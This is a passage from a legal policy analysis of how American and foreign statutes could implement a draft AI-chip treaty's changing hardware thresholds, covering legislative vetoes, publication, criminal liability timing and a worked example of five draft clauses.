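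Congress could also set an end date for the power to change the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) points out that such sunset clauses make an agency depend on Congress to renew its power, and reduce the chance that officials will apply an old power to a new technology in ways Congress did not intend.

Congress might fail to renew the power for reasons unrelated to chips. The Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, and Presidents kept its controls in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a new export law in 2018. Those emergency powers would not normally cover an American company that owned its H100s outright. A chip statute should therefore let only the power to change the threshold expire, so that the last threshold stays in force.

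### The veto that Congress can't have

Members of Congress who distrust the treaty body will want a way to reject a particular threshold. For about fifty years, Congress reserved this kind of power through the legislative veto, a clause that let one house, both houses or a single committee cancel an official's decision without passing a new law. By the early 1980s, hundreds of statutes contained one.

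The immigration law was one of them. Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the House of Representatives vetoed the suspension for him and five others, without debate or a recorded vote. Immigration officials then entered a final deportation order only to implement the veto, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

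Six justices held that the House had altered the legal rights of people outside the legislative branch, which only a new law can do. Justice White wrote in dissent that Congress now had to choose between drafting impossibly specific laws and handing its lawmaking function to agencies. Two weeks later the Court affirmed a ruling against a two-house veto.

So a chip statute can't make a new threshold lapse if the House Foreign Affairs Committee votes against it. If Congress wrote that clause anyway, a court would probably strike it down and leave the rest of the law in place, as courts generally have, and the Secretary would keep the power without the check. Congress can guard against this by stating in the statute that the power ends if a court strikes down the veto. Congress has kept enacting such vetoes even though they are unenforceable. The Congressional Research Service cites a count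 of nearly 1,000 between the decision and the end of 2013. Agencies may comply with them because the same committees approve their budgets.

Giving the decision to Congress's own experts wouldn't work either. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a law under which the Comptroller General, whom Congress can remove, determined budget cuts that the President then had to carry out. The majority reasoned that determining the cuts was executive work because it required judging facts and interpreting the statute, although the law's defenders had called the task mechanical. A congressional office could publish its own calculation of the proper chip limit, but the Secretary would have to be free to ignore it.

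### Reports, waiting periods and fast votes

Congress can, however, require officials to report a planned change and wait before making it, and the justices cited such provisions with approval in *Chadha*. The 1997 computer law, for example, required the President to justify the change to Congress and wait 180 days each time he wanted to raise the level at which exporters had to notify the government.

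| Announced or reported to Congress | New notification level (MTOPS) | In force |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 1999 | 6,500 | Early 2000 |
| 1 February 2000 | 12,500 | 14 August 2000 |
| 30 August 2000 | 28,000 | 26 February 2001 |
| 19 January 2001 | 85,000 | 20 March 2001 |

The wait could leave a new level nearly out of date by the time it took effect. The administration had decided by the summer of 1999 that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were "uncontrollable" because they were so widely available (Federal Register, 1999), but the higher level still had to wait about six months. The 28,000 level, which the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) announced in October 2000, was in force for only 22 days before the next one replaced it. By then the U.S. Congress had cut the wait to 60 days, but it still required a report with reasons. The 85,000 level was the first in the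 table to have the shorter wait, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006). Many members of Congress were also dissatisfied with the reports, because they thought the administration had not clearly assessed the risks to national security.

All four changes loosened a control, so the wait only kept the old restriction in place a little longer. Most changes to a chip limit would tighten control by lowering the limit, and a wait would put the United States in breach of the treaty until the wait ended. Congress should therefore apply the waiting period only to increases. If it also wants time to consider reductions, it can let them take partial effect in the meantime, for example by requiring owners to declare their chips but not yet requiring them to move the chips.

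If a statute counts only days when Congress is in session, a 60-day wait can last several months. Any wait of 30 days or more would outlast an emergency order under the draft treaty. Some statutes automatically lengthen the wait if Congress passes a resolution against the change, to allow time for a presidential veto and an override vote. The Supreme Court has never ruled on that kind of extension.

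Congress can make the waiting period useful by giving itself a fast-track procedure, with a prescribed text for the resolution, deadlines for committees and limits on debate. A joint resolution of disapproval needs the President's signature, and he will usually protect his own Secretary's decision, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of each house to override a veto. If the law instead required approval, the threshold would not change until Congress voted yes, and either house could block the change by doing nothing.

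Legal commentators disagree about whether requiring Congress to approve a rule amounts to a one-house veto. The debate has centered on the REINS Act, a bill that would require Congress to approve every major federal rule. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress runs less risk if the official submits a true proposal rather than a rule the official already has power to issue. A law that sets a band could follow this distinction. The Secretary could set a number within the band at once, subject to disapproval, but could only propose a number below its floor.

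The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress disapprove most agency rules through a fast-track process, so it would apply to a chip threshold changed by rule even if the chip statute didn't mention the act. An agency must send a rule to both houses and the Comptroller General before it takes effect. A major rule, generally one with an annual effect of $100 million or more on the economy, must also wait 60 days unless the agency shows good cause to act sooner. Senators can't filibuster a disapproval resolution that meets the act's deadlines. If Congress overturns a rule, the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form unless a new law authorizes it.

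Under that last provision, if Congress disapproved a reduction to eight, one statute would require the Secretary to match the annex and another would forbid it, so the chip statute should specify which prevails. The act also covers only rules made by federal agencies. If the chip statute refers to the annex as amended, a Council vote changes the limit without an agency rule, and Congress receives no report unless the chip statute requires one.

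### Condition 23

Congress has the most influence before a treaty body acts. Under Condition 23 of the Senate's 1997 resolution, the President must notify the Senate Foreign Relations Committee within 10 days after the Director-General circulates a proposal to add a chemical to the convention's lists. He must then send the committee a report within 60 days of the circulation, or within 30 days after the Executive Council recommends the addition, whichever comes first. The report must cover the likely impact on American industry, the costs and benefits for national security, and the effect on American inspection duties. Before the Council acts, he must also consult the Senate about whether the United States should object.

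The deadlines fit the convention's procedure well. Even if the Council recommended a chemical on the day the proposal arrived, the report would be due 30 days later, leaving another 60 days to object. The condition doesn't delay the process, because no step in the treaty has to wait for the report. The Senate is informed and consulted but does not vote.

In practice, officials consulted industry late. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of chemicals on 16 October 2018, and Russia proposed three more on 7 December. The Commerce Department published its questions for companies on 14 August 2019, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Impact of Proposed Additions to the "Annex on Chemicals"* (2019). That was 302 days after the first proposal, and the 60 days for the report had almost certainly run out. The bureau gave chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical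 firms 30 days to send figures and descriptions of any harm. It received no comments. The parties adopted the additions 75 days after the comment deadline.

The silence probably had more to do with the chemicals, which few companies had any use for, than with the procedure. But a company that objected would also have been asking the government to abandon a proposal the government had sponsored ten months earlier.

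An inquiry about a lower chip limit would draw many more replies, and the draft treaty's Council would not wait for them, since it can vote after seeking consensus for 24 hours. Commerce could instead invite comments once a year on what limits of twelve, eight and four chips would cost owners, so that the President would have the answers when a proposal arrived.

### Making officials object in time

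If a treaty treats silence as consent, as the draft chip treaty does for amendments, Congress may want to do more than require consultation. In its resolution of consent, the Senate could require the President to reject every amendment before the deadline unless two-thirds of the senators present had approved it.

The 1997 resolution contains similar orders. In Condition 6 the Senate required an American representative to attend every conference on amending the chemical convention and to vote yes or no on each proposal, since an absent or abstaining delegate could not have stopped an amendment. In Condition 7 it ordered that the President "shall block" any effort to have the Australia Group accept that the convention requires its members to remove their chemical export controls.

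Presidents may not regard such orders as binding in every case. After the Senate approved the resolution by 74 votes to 26, Clinton (1997) promised to implement the conditions "without prejudice to my Constitutional authorities". He listed the conduct of diplomatic exchanges among those authorities. A later President could use the same argument to justify staying silent on the ninetieth day.

Courts would probably not intervene. In 1977 Alaskan whale hunters asked a federal judge to make the Secretary of State object to a vote of the International Whaling Commission, and he ordered the objection. The D.C. Circuit overturned the order in *Adams v. Vance* (1978), reasoning that a court needs an extraordinarily strong case before it directs diplomacy. No statute required an objection in that case, so a clear statutory duty to object would help future plaintiffs, though their case would still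 be difficult.

Congress has firmer control over domestic law, and could provide that an amendment takes effect there only if the President signs and publishes an acceptance before the deadline. If he let the deadline pass without responding, the amendment would bind the United States under the treaty but not its companies under domestic law, which would give him a reason to decide.

An automatic objection also creates a diplomatic problem. Under the draft chip treaty, one rejection stops an amendment for every party, so a Senate that was merely slow would block it for all of them. No state can refuse ordinary threshold changes, so Congress can at most try to instruct the American delegate how to vote on them.

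### Publishing the new limit

Section 552(a)(1) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code requires federal agencies to publish their generally applicable rules in the Federal Register. If an agency fails to publish such a rule, the government can't hold people to it if they lacked "actual and timely notice". Once the agency publishes the rule, everyone is presumed to know it. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers lost an insurance claim because of a published regulation they had never heard of.

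This protection does not apply to the Council, because a treaty body isn't a federal agency. When a statute refers to the annex as amended, the new limit takes effect through the statute, so Commerce issues no rule that it would have to publish. The company with sixteen H100s could therefore miss the reduction to eight even if it read the Federal Register every day.

Congress can fix this by requiring the Secretary to publish each change within five working days and by barring penalties for anything a company did before publication. The Secretary would have no choice about the number, so Congress should also exempt the notice from public comment, which would keep the delay to about a week.

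Letters could be even faster, because a person with actual notice can't use the lack of publication as a defense. Commerce would know the address of every owner that had already declared a cluster, but the owners who most need a letter after the limit is reduced are those who were under the old limit and had nothing to declare. A statute could require anyone with more than half the current limit to register only a name and address, though this would extend the law to owners who are under the limit.

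### What the company has to know

Publication establishes the current limit, but a criminal law must also be clear enough for ordinary people to understand. "More than 126,720 TPP" easily meets that standard, but "AI chip" may not, because the term has no clear boundary. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that companies can be expected to consult the law and may be able to ask the agency what it means. Commerce already classifies products for exporters who ask, and it could do the same for chip owners. Prosecutors could then bring charges only over chips on a published list, leaving doubtful cases to civil penalties.

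The word "knowingly" in a statute does not always protect an owner who is unaware of a rule. In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), a company shipped acid without the required description on the shipping papers. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates" the regulation, and the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to prove the company knew the regulation existed. The Court reasoned that people who handle dangerous materials should expect rules about them. Under a similar chip statute, a prosecutor might need to show only that the company knew it had sixteen H100s.

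An owner who did nothing has a better argument. Los Angeles once made it a crime for anyone with a felony conviction to stay in the city for more than five days without registering with the police. Virginia Lambert had lived there for years and didn't know she had to register. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed her conviction because she had merely remained where she was and nothing had prompted her to ask about the law.

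Like the defendant in *Lambert*, a company whose servers become illegal overnight because of a vote abroad has done nothing new. Still, a court would expect anyone who had spent that much on chips to keep track of the rules for them. *Lambert* would be much more persuasive if the limit fell far enough to include a hobbyist with a few gaming cards. Congress could avoid the argument by punishing only people who know that their hardware exceeds the published limit. That would make prosecutions harder, though a warning letter would supply proof of knowledge.

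### When liability starts

The Constitution bars ex post facto laws, which punish conduct that was legal at the time. This bar would not protect a company that kept undeclared servers after the limit fell. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia seize liquor that a man had bought legally before the state banned possessing it, because the law reached only his continued possession. But if Commerce published the new limit seven months late, as it did with the nerve agents, it could not retroactively criminalize a company's failure to declare its servers before publication.

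Congress could set separate starting dates for the duty to declare chips and the penalties for failing to do so. The duty might begin when the new limit is published, civil penalties 60 days later and criminal liability after 180 days. The treaty's inspectors would lose little from the delay in criminal liability, since owners would already have to declare their chips. Owners who moved or divided their chips to escape the new limit could face prosecution from the day of publication, because they plainly knew about it.

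A reduction may also end before prosecutors act on violations of it. The government could cite *Curtiss-Wright*, in which the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for sales made during an arms ban, even though the President had lifted the ban before the Court ruled. A clause expressly preserving liability for earlier violations would remove any doubt after an emergency order lapsed.

The hardest case is an emergency order that no American official has published. Supporters of immediate criminal liability could argue that owners who heard rumors of a lower limit would scatter their chips while the Secretary drafted her notice. They could add that *Sharpnack* allowed prison for breaking Texas laws that no federal official had republished. But Texas had published those laws itself, whereas a new limit that appeared only on a treaty body's website would come from an organization most owners had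 never dealt with, perhaps in wording American lawyers had not checked.

No one should face prison for violating a new limit until the Secretary has published notice of it. Under that rule, a President who opposed the treaty could prevent prosecutions by ordering the Secretary not to publish. Congress could make publication a duty that the courts can enforce, and let civil penalties apply before publication to any owner who had received the new limit in writing.

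## How other legal systems do it

Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention had to start controlling the same new nerve agents on 7 June 2020, which allows a direct comparison of domestic methods. The American rule came 214 days late. Singapore published its order on 6 May, to take effect on 7 June, according to Enviliance's *Singapore adds new substances covered by Chemical Weapons Prohibition Act*. Australia registered its regulations on 2 June, and China's industry ministry issued a new list the same week. Canada's statute already tracked changes to the convention's list. The list in Britain's statute seems never to have included the new agents, but officials require licenses for them anyway.

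Most of these countries also give legislatures more freedom to delegate than the United States does. Britain has no constitutional limit on how much lawmaking power Parliament may hand to ministers. In *Victorian Stevedoring v. Dignan* (1931), Australia's High Court upheld a statute that let the government make almost any regulation about employing transport workers. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a carbon-pricing law that lets the cabinet change which fuels the law covers, although Justice Suzanne Côté thought the power went too far. Germany is much stricter, particularly for criminal laws.

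### Statutes that follow the treaty

Canada's chemical weapons statute has the clearest wording. The Government of Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995) defines the convention as the text signed in 1993 "as amended from time to time pursuant to Article XV". Article XV contains both the hard and the easy procedure for changing the convention, so the definition covers new entries on the chemical list. It does not cover guidelines that the parties adopt under other articles. WorldECR's *Canada adds Salisbury attack chemicals to control list* (2020) reports that the foreign minister announced on 10 March 2020, 89 days before the deadline, that Canada was controlling the Novichok nerve agents under this act. Under the definition's wording, the new entries would have counted without the announcement, but it gave companies advance notice.

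Britain's statute is less clear about whether changes to the treaty's list apply automatically. Section 19 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* forbids anyone to use or possess certain chemicals without a license, even for a permitted purpose such as research. It covers any chemical "listed in Schedule 1 to the annex on chemicals to the Convention". The act reprints that schedule "for ease of reference", which suggests that the treaty's own list is the law and the printed one is only a copy. But the act defines the convention as the one signed in Paris on 13 January 1993, without the words "as amended", and section 36 lets a minister amend the act by order to give effect to a change in the convention.

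A defendant could argue that section 36 would have little purpose if the act kept up with the treaty automatically. Prosecutors could reply that ministers need an order only to correct the printed copy or to change other parts of the act. The government has acted as if the prosecutors' reading were right. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* treats the four entries added in 2019 as chemicals that need a license, but its list of relevant legislation includes no order adding them. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Annual Report for 2020 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2021) doesn't mention one either. The question may never reach a court, because the penalty under section 19 is only a fine and few people have any use for these substances, but it probably would under a chip law with prison terms.

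Officials have also gone beyond the treaty's list. Since April 2017 they have required licenses for chemicals that share a structure with a listed one but have a different registry number, and since January 2020 they have required them for one part of the ricin molecule. A department that read a chip statute in the same way could add a close copy of a covered chip by updating a web page. This would save time, but chip owners could reasonably complain that the department had used a web page to widen a criminal law.

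Britain requires companies to report Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals in any quantity, including amounts too small for the site-by-site declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2020, according to the annual report, nine organizations filed full declarations for Schedule 2 and four for Schedule 3, while 258 reported smaller amounts. If the convention's thresholds fell, officials would already know which organizations to contact. A similar chip law would let officials identify a company with sixteen H100s before the limit dropped to eight, but it would also put reporting duties on perhaps twenty times as many owners.

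### Regulations that follow the treaty

An American agency can't write a regulation that follows an outside text as it changes, because the Federal Register's rules allow the agency to incorporate only a specific, dated edition. British and Canadian officials can write such regulations, within limits.

British lawyers call such a reference "ambulatory", because it moves with the text it cites. Section 306A of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* lets ministers write shipping regulations that refer to an international instrument "as modified from time to time". In a note on *Section 106* of the Deregulation Act 2015, which created this power, officials explained that international shipping rules change regularly, and that ministers had been carrying over each change through a mixture of statutes and regulations that was "confusing to industry and the regulator alike". The work was slow, and inspectors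 in foreign ports sometimes challenged British ships because British law had fallen behind.

The section deals with several problems that the American ozone definition leaves open:

- A "modification" includes supplementary provision made under the treaty, as well as changes to its text. That would probably cover a decision that fills a gap, such as the methyl bromide conditions the D.C. Circuit declined to enforce.
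- Regulations can follow a replacement treaty, so a successor agreement doesn't require a new statute.
- Ministers can specify when a change counts as taking effect, which avoids binding companies before the treaty binds the country.

Ministers are still using the power in section 306A. The UK government's draft *The Merchant Shipping Safety of Navigation Regulations 2027* cite it and refer to Chapter V of the annex to the convention on safety of life at sea. Governments amend that annex by tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough of them object. So if the UK does not object, British shipowners' duties can change without it taking any further action.

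Parliament worries that it never sees the new rule. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which checks regulations for both Houses, has treated ambulatory references as improper unless the parent act authorizes them, because they let an outside body write the law. In the notes attached to regulations that use section 306A, the government has promised to announce changes to both Houses and to issue guidance to the industry before the changes take effect. These promises protect shipowners less than a statute would, since a court could not easily enforce them.

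Canada has gone further and made the power general. The *Incorporation by Reference in Regulations Act*, which became law in June 2015, lets anyone with power to make a federal regulation incorporate either one dated version of a document or the document "as it is amended from time to time". They can also incorporate an index, rate or number, such as a chip threshold. They face tighter limits on incorporating their own documents, because otherwise a ministry could avoid the procedure for making regulations by citing a paper it could rewrite at will.

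Opponents objected mostly that people subject to the rules would not be able to find out enough about them. In a speech on openparliament.ca, one member of Parliament argued that readers need to know how and why an outside body changed its text, but often have no access to that information. Elizabeth May, then the Green Party's leader, opposed the law in 2013 and later told a parliamentary committee that incorporation by reference "as a blanket principle is anti-democratic", according to openparliament.ca.

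The law addresses part of the complaint. Officials don't have to register or publish the incorporated text, but they must ensure that it is accessible. A court can't convict someone of breaking a rule that depends on the text unless the text was accessible at the time. This is close to the publication rule that a chip statute needs, but "accessible" is a weaker requirement than "published". A new limit posted on a treaty body's website might well count as accessible before most owners had heard of it.

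Australia presumes the opposite. Under section 14 of its Legislation Act 2003, a regulation may not adopt an outside document "as in force or existing from time to time" unless the parent act shows a contrary intention, so the default is a dated reference. *Documents incorporated by reference*, official guidance from the Federal Register of Legislation, includes treaties among the documents that agencies may incorporate and uses the term "dynamic incorporation" for references that follow later changes. If Parliament wanted chip regulations to follow the annex, it would have to show that intention in the chip act. This is close to American practice, where the agency can rely on a moving definition if Congress puts it in the statute, but Australian agencies don't need separate approval from the office that publishes the rules.

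### Lists that officials rewrite on time

For the 2019 nerve agents, Australian officials used the older method and copied the new entries into a regulation. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Amendment (Annex on Chemicals) Regulations 2020* (2020) added them to the end of the existing schedule, under a heading that gave the date of the treaty change. The regulations appeared on the register 175 days after the convention's Director-General notified governments and five days before the deadline.

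According to DFAT's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, Australian officials had to amend the customs regulations on prohibited imports as well as the chemical weapons regulations. The customs change took effect on 7 June, and officials also checked that the defense department's export list covered the chemicals. If officials carrying out a chip treaty updated only one of three such lists, a company could have to declare chips that it had imported without any control.

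Australia and the United States both relied on officials to copy a list, and both had 180 days to do it. Australia finished in time and Singapore, using the same method, finished even earlier, so the method itself does not explain the American delay. The American bureau had to coordinate several legal powers and had no deadline in its statute, while officials in Canberra and Singapore evidently treated the treaty's date as their own deadline.

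China's method matters most for a chip treaty that would give the United States and China joint control of the threshold. Under the Regulations on the Administration of Controlled Chemicals, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in December 1995, the ministry responsible for the chemical industry proposes the lists of controlled chemicals and publishes them once the State Council approves. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology used this procedure in June 2020 to issue a new list that included the chemicals added to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

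The procedure can work quickly when the government wants it to. But the 1995 regulations set no deadline for the ministry to match a treaty, and neither a vote of the legislature nor a company's lawsuit would be likely to hurry the State Council. A treaty could compensate by requiring each government to publish its revised list within a set number of days, so that other governments could check the published text. However, China's Legislation Law reserves crimes and punishments for the national legislature, so imprisoning people for undeclared chips would require a statute in China too.

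### Germany and the definition of a crime

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, expressly limits delegation. Article 80 lets a statute authorize the federal government, a minister or a state government to issue ordinances, but the statute must specify the "content, purpose and scope" of the power. Under Article 103, the state can punish an act only if a law defined it as a crime beforehand. The Federal Constitutional Court reads this to mean that the legislature must settle the main conditions for criminal punishment and that people must be able to tell from the law what it forbids.

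The court allows "dynamic" references, the German term for references to another text as it changes, but is wary of them because the legislature may lose control over the content of its own law. It reviews them more strictly where basic rights or criminal penalties are involved. In September 2016 it struck down a criminal clause in a statute on beef labeling. The clause threatened up to a year in prison for breaking European Union rules on the subject, but only where a ministry's ordinance said that the clause applied. Readers could not tell from the statute which violations were crimes, and the ministry had in effect decided that for the legislature.

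In March 2020 the same court upheld criminal clauses in the food and feed code that also relied on European rules and a ministerial ordinance. This time, the code itself described the forbidden conduct, and the ministry could attach the penalty only to European rules that matched it. A German chip statute would therefore have a fair chance of being upheld if it criminalized keeping undeclared covered hardware, stated the threshold's purpose and range, and left the exact number to an ordinance. A clause that punished "violations of the treaty, as the ministry shall designate" would very probably fail. The chances of a clause that referred directly to the annex as amended would lie somewhere between the two, and a threshold that could fall without limit would be the hardest to defend.

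Germany's drug law ties domestic rules to a treaty. Section 1 of the Narcotics Act puts controlled drugs in three annexes, and the government normally needs expert advice and the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, to change them. When a change to the lists under the United Nations drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 makes an amendment necessary, the health ministry may make it alone, without the Bundesrat. The corresponding American provision, section 811(d) of the Controlled Substances Act, states that the Attorney General "shall" act, whereas the German ministry is only "authorized" to, so there is a risk that it does nothing.

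The ministry can also add a drug by ordinance in an urgent case without any treaty change, but the ordinance expires after a year. Congress took nearly the same approach to the temporary drug listings in *Touby*. These two legal systems have very different constitutions, yet both use expiry to control urgent listings, which is some evidence that a 30-day emergency change to a chip threshold could fit into ordinary law.

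### The numbers the European Commission can change

The European Union comes closest to having a chip threshold that an official must revise. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law can let the Commission, the EU's executive, amend only the law's "non-essential elements" through a "delegated act". The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power. The EU's Court of Justice enforces the restriction to non-essential elements. In 2012 it annulled rules on sea border patrols because they gave guards powers over people, which required political choices reserved for the legislature. Lowering a chip limit from sixteen to eight looks like a non-essential change, but lowering it until it covered home computers might not be. A European judge would ask much the same question about details and policy as Justice Gorsuch does.

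The EU's list of dual-use goods is the more established example. Article 17 of Regulation 2021/821 requires the Commission to keep the list in line with the "relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted in export control groups or under treaties. Once the Commission adopts an update, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have two months to object. Either can extend the period by two months, and either can block the update by objecting. If neither objects, the new list applies in every member state without national legislation, though national governments issue the licenses and set the penalties.

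The Commission adopted the update on 8 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 November. It added controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment that the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block consensus, had not formally adopted. The Commission relied on commitments that EU members had made. If the law had mentioned only "obligations" and not "commitments", one hostile Wassenaar member could have blocked updates to the European list. A chip statute that let officials follow commitments as well as treaty changes would have the same flexibility, but would give companies somewhat less certainty.

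The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets a numerical threshold much like the ones in the draft chip treaty. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then notify the Commission and take on extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, though it may argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. The Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to change the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", given developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and can extend that by three more.

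That instruction resembles the purpose-based wording for a chip statute, because it ties the number to technical change instead of to another body's vote. But it supports both lowering and raising the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. On the threefold yearly trend that Scher and colleagues use, a threshold that caught a certain ability in August 2024, when the act came into force, would need to be about 9 × 10²³ by October 2026. Yet "state of the art" suggests that the duties are for the most advanced models, and the threshold would have to rise to match the far greater computation those models now take. A company that fell just inside a new threshold could argue that the Commission had relied on the wrong part of the instruction. The drafters of a chip statute should say whether the number is meant to reflect a fixed level of danger or the most advanced technology.

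The Commission had not used this power by the end of 2025, so nobody yet knows how it would choose. But it had published a number without a delegated act, in its July 2025 guidelines, which gave 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model counts as "general-purpose". Guidelines don't bind the courts, and neither Parliament nor the Council could veto them. A regulator could easily use guidelines in the same way to set a number for "AI chip".

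The EU Council's right to object is a real check on delegated acts. In July 2019 the Council blocked one on how cars exchange data with one another and with roadside equipment, after governments disagreed over whether it favored a Wi-Fi standard over 5G. Either House of the British Parliament can annul an order that only updates the printed list in the Chemical Weapons Act, while any other change to the act needs the approval of both. Either house of the Australian Parliament can disallow a regulation. In the United States, Congress cannot give either of its houses this kind of veto under *INS v. Chadha*.

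The months allowed for objections, like a waiting period in Congress, would leave a falling chip limit out of date by the time it took effect. The British and Australian vetoes avoid that delay because the rule can take effect first and the legislature can cancel it later.

| Law | Operative words | List or number it governs | How a treaty change takes effect | Legislature's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
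| Canada, chemical weapons act | "as amended from time to time pursuant to Article XV" | The convention's chemical list | Automatically | A new statute |
| Canada, regulations since 2015 | "as it is amended from time to time" | Any outside document, index, rate or number | Automatically, if the regulation is worded that way | A new statute |
| Britain, chemical weapons act | "listed in Schedule 1 to the annex on chemicals" | The convention's chemical list | Automatically, as officials read it; a minister may also amend the printed list | Either House can annul an order that changes only the list |
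| Britain, section 306A | "as modified from time to time" | The annex on safety at sea | Automatically, if the regulation is worded that way | Ministers promise to inform both Houses |
| Australia | No dynamic reference unless the act shows "contrary intention" | The convention's chemical list | Officials amend the regulations | Either house can disallow them |
| Germany, Narcotics Act | The ministry is "authorized" to amend where necessary | The United Nations drug lists | By ministerial ordinance | The statute must fix the content, purpose and scope of the power |
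| EU, dual-use list | "relevant obligations and commitments" | The export control groups' lists | By delegated act | Two to four months to object |
| EU, AI Act | "reflect the state of the art" | The threshold of 10²⁵ operations | No treaty link; the Commission revises it by delegated act | Three to six months to object |
| China | The ministry proposes and the State Council approves | The convention's chemical list | The ministry publishes a new list | None in the procedure |

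## A worked example: one threshold change under five drafts

The choice among these methods affects only a sentence or two of a statute. The example below applies four treaty changes to five versions of one American chip act, which differ only in how they define covered hardware. In every version, owners must declare covered hardware to the Secretary of Commerce. An owner who fails to declare it faces a civil penalty, and one who knowingly fails to can go to prison.

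A laboratory owns twelve H100s, all in one room. Together they have 190,080 TPP and would have cost about $375,000 in 2025. The treaty starts with a limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP, so the laboratory has nothing to declare. Ordinary changes take effect 180 days after the treaty body notifies governments. This example uses the delay from the Chemical Weapons Convention because the draft chip treaty sets none. Day 0 is the day of the notice.

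### The five clauses

- Fixed definition: "Covered hardware means any set of AI chips with a total TPP of more than 253,440."
- Dated reference: "Covered hardware means hardware to which the Treaty's definitions applied on the date of enactment of this Act."
- Reference as amended: "Covered hardware means hardware to which the Treaty applies, including any change to its definitions that is in force for the United States."
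- Update by rule: "Covered hardware means any set of AI chips with a total TPP above the figure set by the Secretary, who shall by rule revise that figure to conform to the Treaty's limit in force for the United States."
- Combined clause: "Within seven days after notice of a new Treaty limit, the Secretary shall publish it in the Federal Register with the date on which it enters into force for the United States, and it shall apply from that date or from publication, whichever is later, but never above 253,440 TPP or below 63,360 TPP."

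The combined clause needs supporting provisions. If the treaty uses memory bandwidth instead of TPP, the band runs from 53,600 gigabytes per second (sixteen H100s) down to 13,400 (four H100s). Civil penalties for failing to declare newly covered hardware start 60 days after a lower limit applies, and criminal liability starts after 180 days. Anyone who moves or divides hardware to escape a published limit is liable immediately. An emergency order only requires owners to keep their hardware where it is until the Council votes.

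Under the dated reference, the act would cover nothing if Congress passed it before the treaty entered into force, because no definitions would have applied on the date of enactment. A drafter should name the version of the treaty text as well as the date.

### Case one: the limit falls from sixteen to eight

The treaty body lowers the limit from sixteen H100-equivalents to eight, or 126,720 TPP, effective day 180. A footnote in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* mentions that sixteen is twice the limit the book called clearly safe, so the cut would only bring the treaty back to the book's number.

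Under the fixed definition and the dated reference, the laboratory never has to declare its chips, and prosecutors have nothing to charge it with. The United States is in breach of the treaty from day 180. The breach would probably come to light through the register of clusters, which the draft treaty requires each government to update at least every 90 days with the location, type and quantity of the chips. By day 270 the United States would have filed a register that left out the laboratory. Commerce couldn't demand the missing details, because the statute would give it no power over an owner of twelve H100s.

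Any other party could then raise the matter. The United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, call for sanctions or require the country to give up AI hardware. Congress could end the breach by enacting the new threshold, but if it moved at the same speed as it did after the methyl bromide vote, it would do so around day 400.

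Under the reference as amended, the laboratory has to declare its chips on day 180. Prosecutors could charge it from that day, and they might only have to prove that it knew it had twelve H100s. Its best defense would be that Congress cannot adopt a treaty body's future votes. No American court has directly decided whether it can. If Congress copied the ozone definition in the U.S. Code, which includes adjustments as soon as the parties vote for them, the duty would start about six months earlier.

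The timing of an update by rule depends on how fast officials work. If they took as long as they did with the nerve agents, the new figure would take effect on day 394, 214 days after the treaty change. Until then the laboratory would be breaking no American law, and the Secretary could not criminalize its conduct retroactively. On the draft treaty's assumptions about speed, twelve H100s could perform about 2.2 × 10²³ operations in those 214 days without any monitoring. That is more than a fifth of the amount at which the treaty bans a training run. The United States would also file at least two incomplete registers.

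The word "shall" would help less than it seems to, because few people could sue over the delay. Chip owners gain from the delay, and a group worried about AI would find it much harder to show harm to its members than the environmental group did in the methyl bromide case.

Under the combined clause, the Secretary publishes the new limit by day 7 and the laboratory must declare its chips on day 180. It can face civil penalties from day 240 and criminal charges from day 360. Prosecutors could therefore bring a criminal case 34 days before the laboratory would have had to declare anything under the update by rule. But if the Secretary missed her seven-day deadline by months, the laboratory's duty would also start late, and there would again be few plaintiffs to challenge the delay. Civil penalties for owners who had received the new limit in writing would reduce that risk.

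The laboratory could also avoid coverage by selling four chips within the 180 days, since a set of exactly eight is not "more than" eight. The treaty requires 14 days' notice, so if the sale had to be complete by day 180, notice would be due by day 166. But it is unclear whether the draft's ban on splitting up clusters applies before a lower limit takes effect, so Congress should specify which transfers count as evasion. Selling the chips to a declared data center puts them under monitoring, while lending them to the department next door does not. The drafters expect some small owners would have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely, so the statute should make that at least as easy as selling them.

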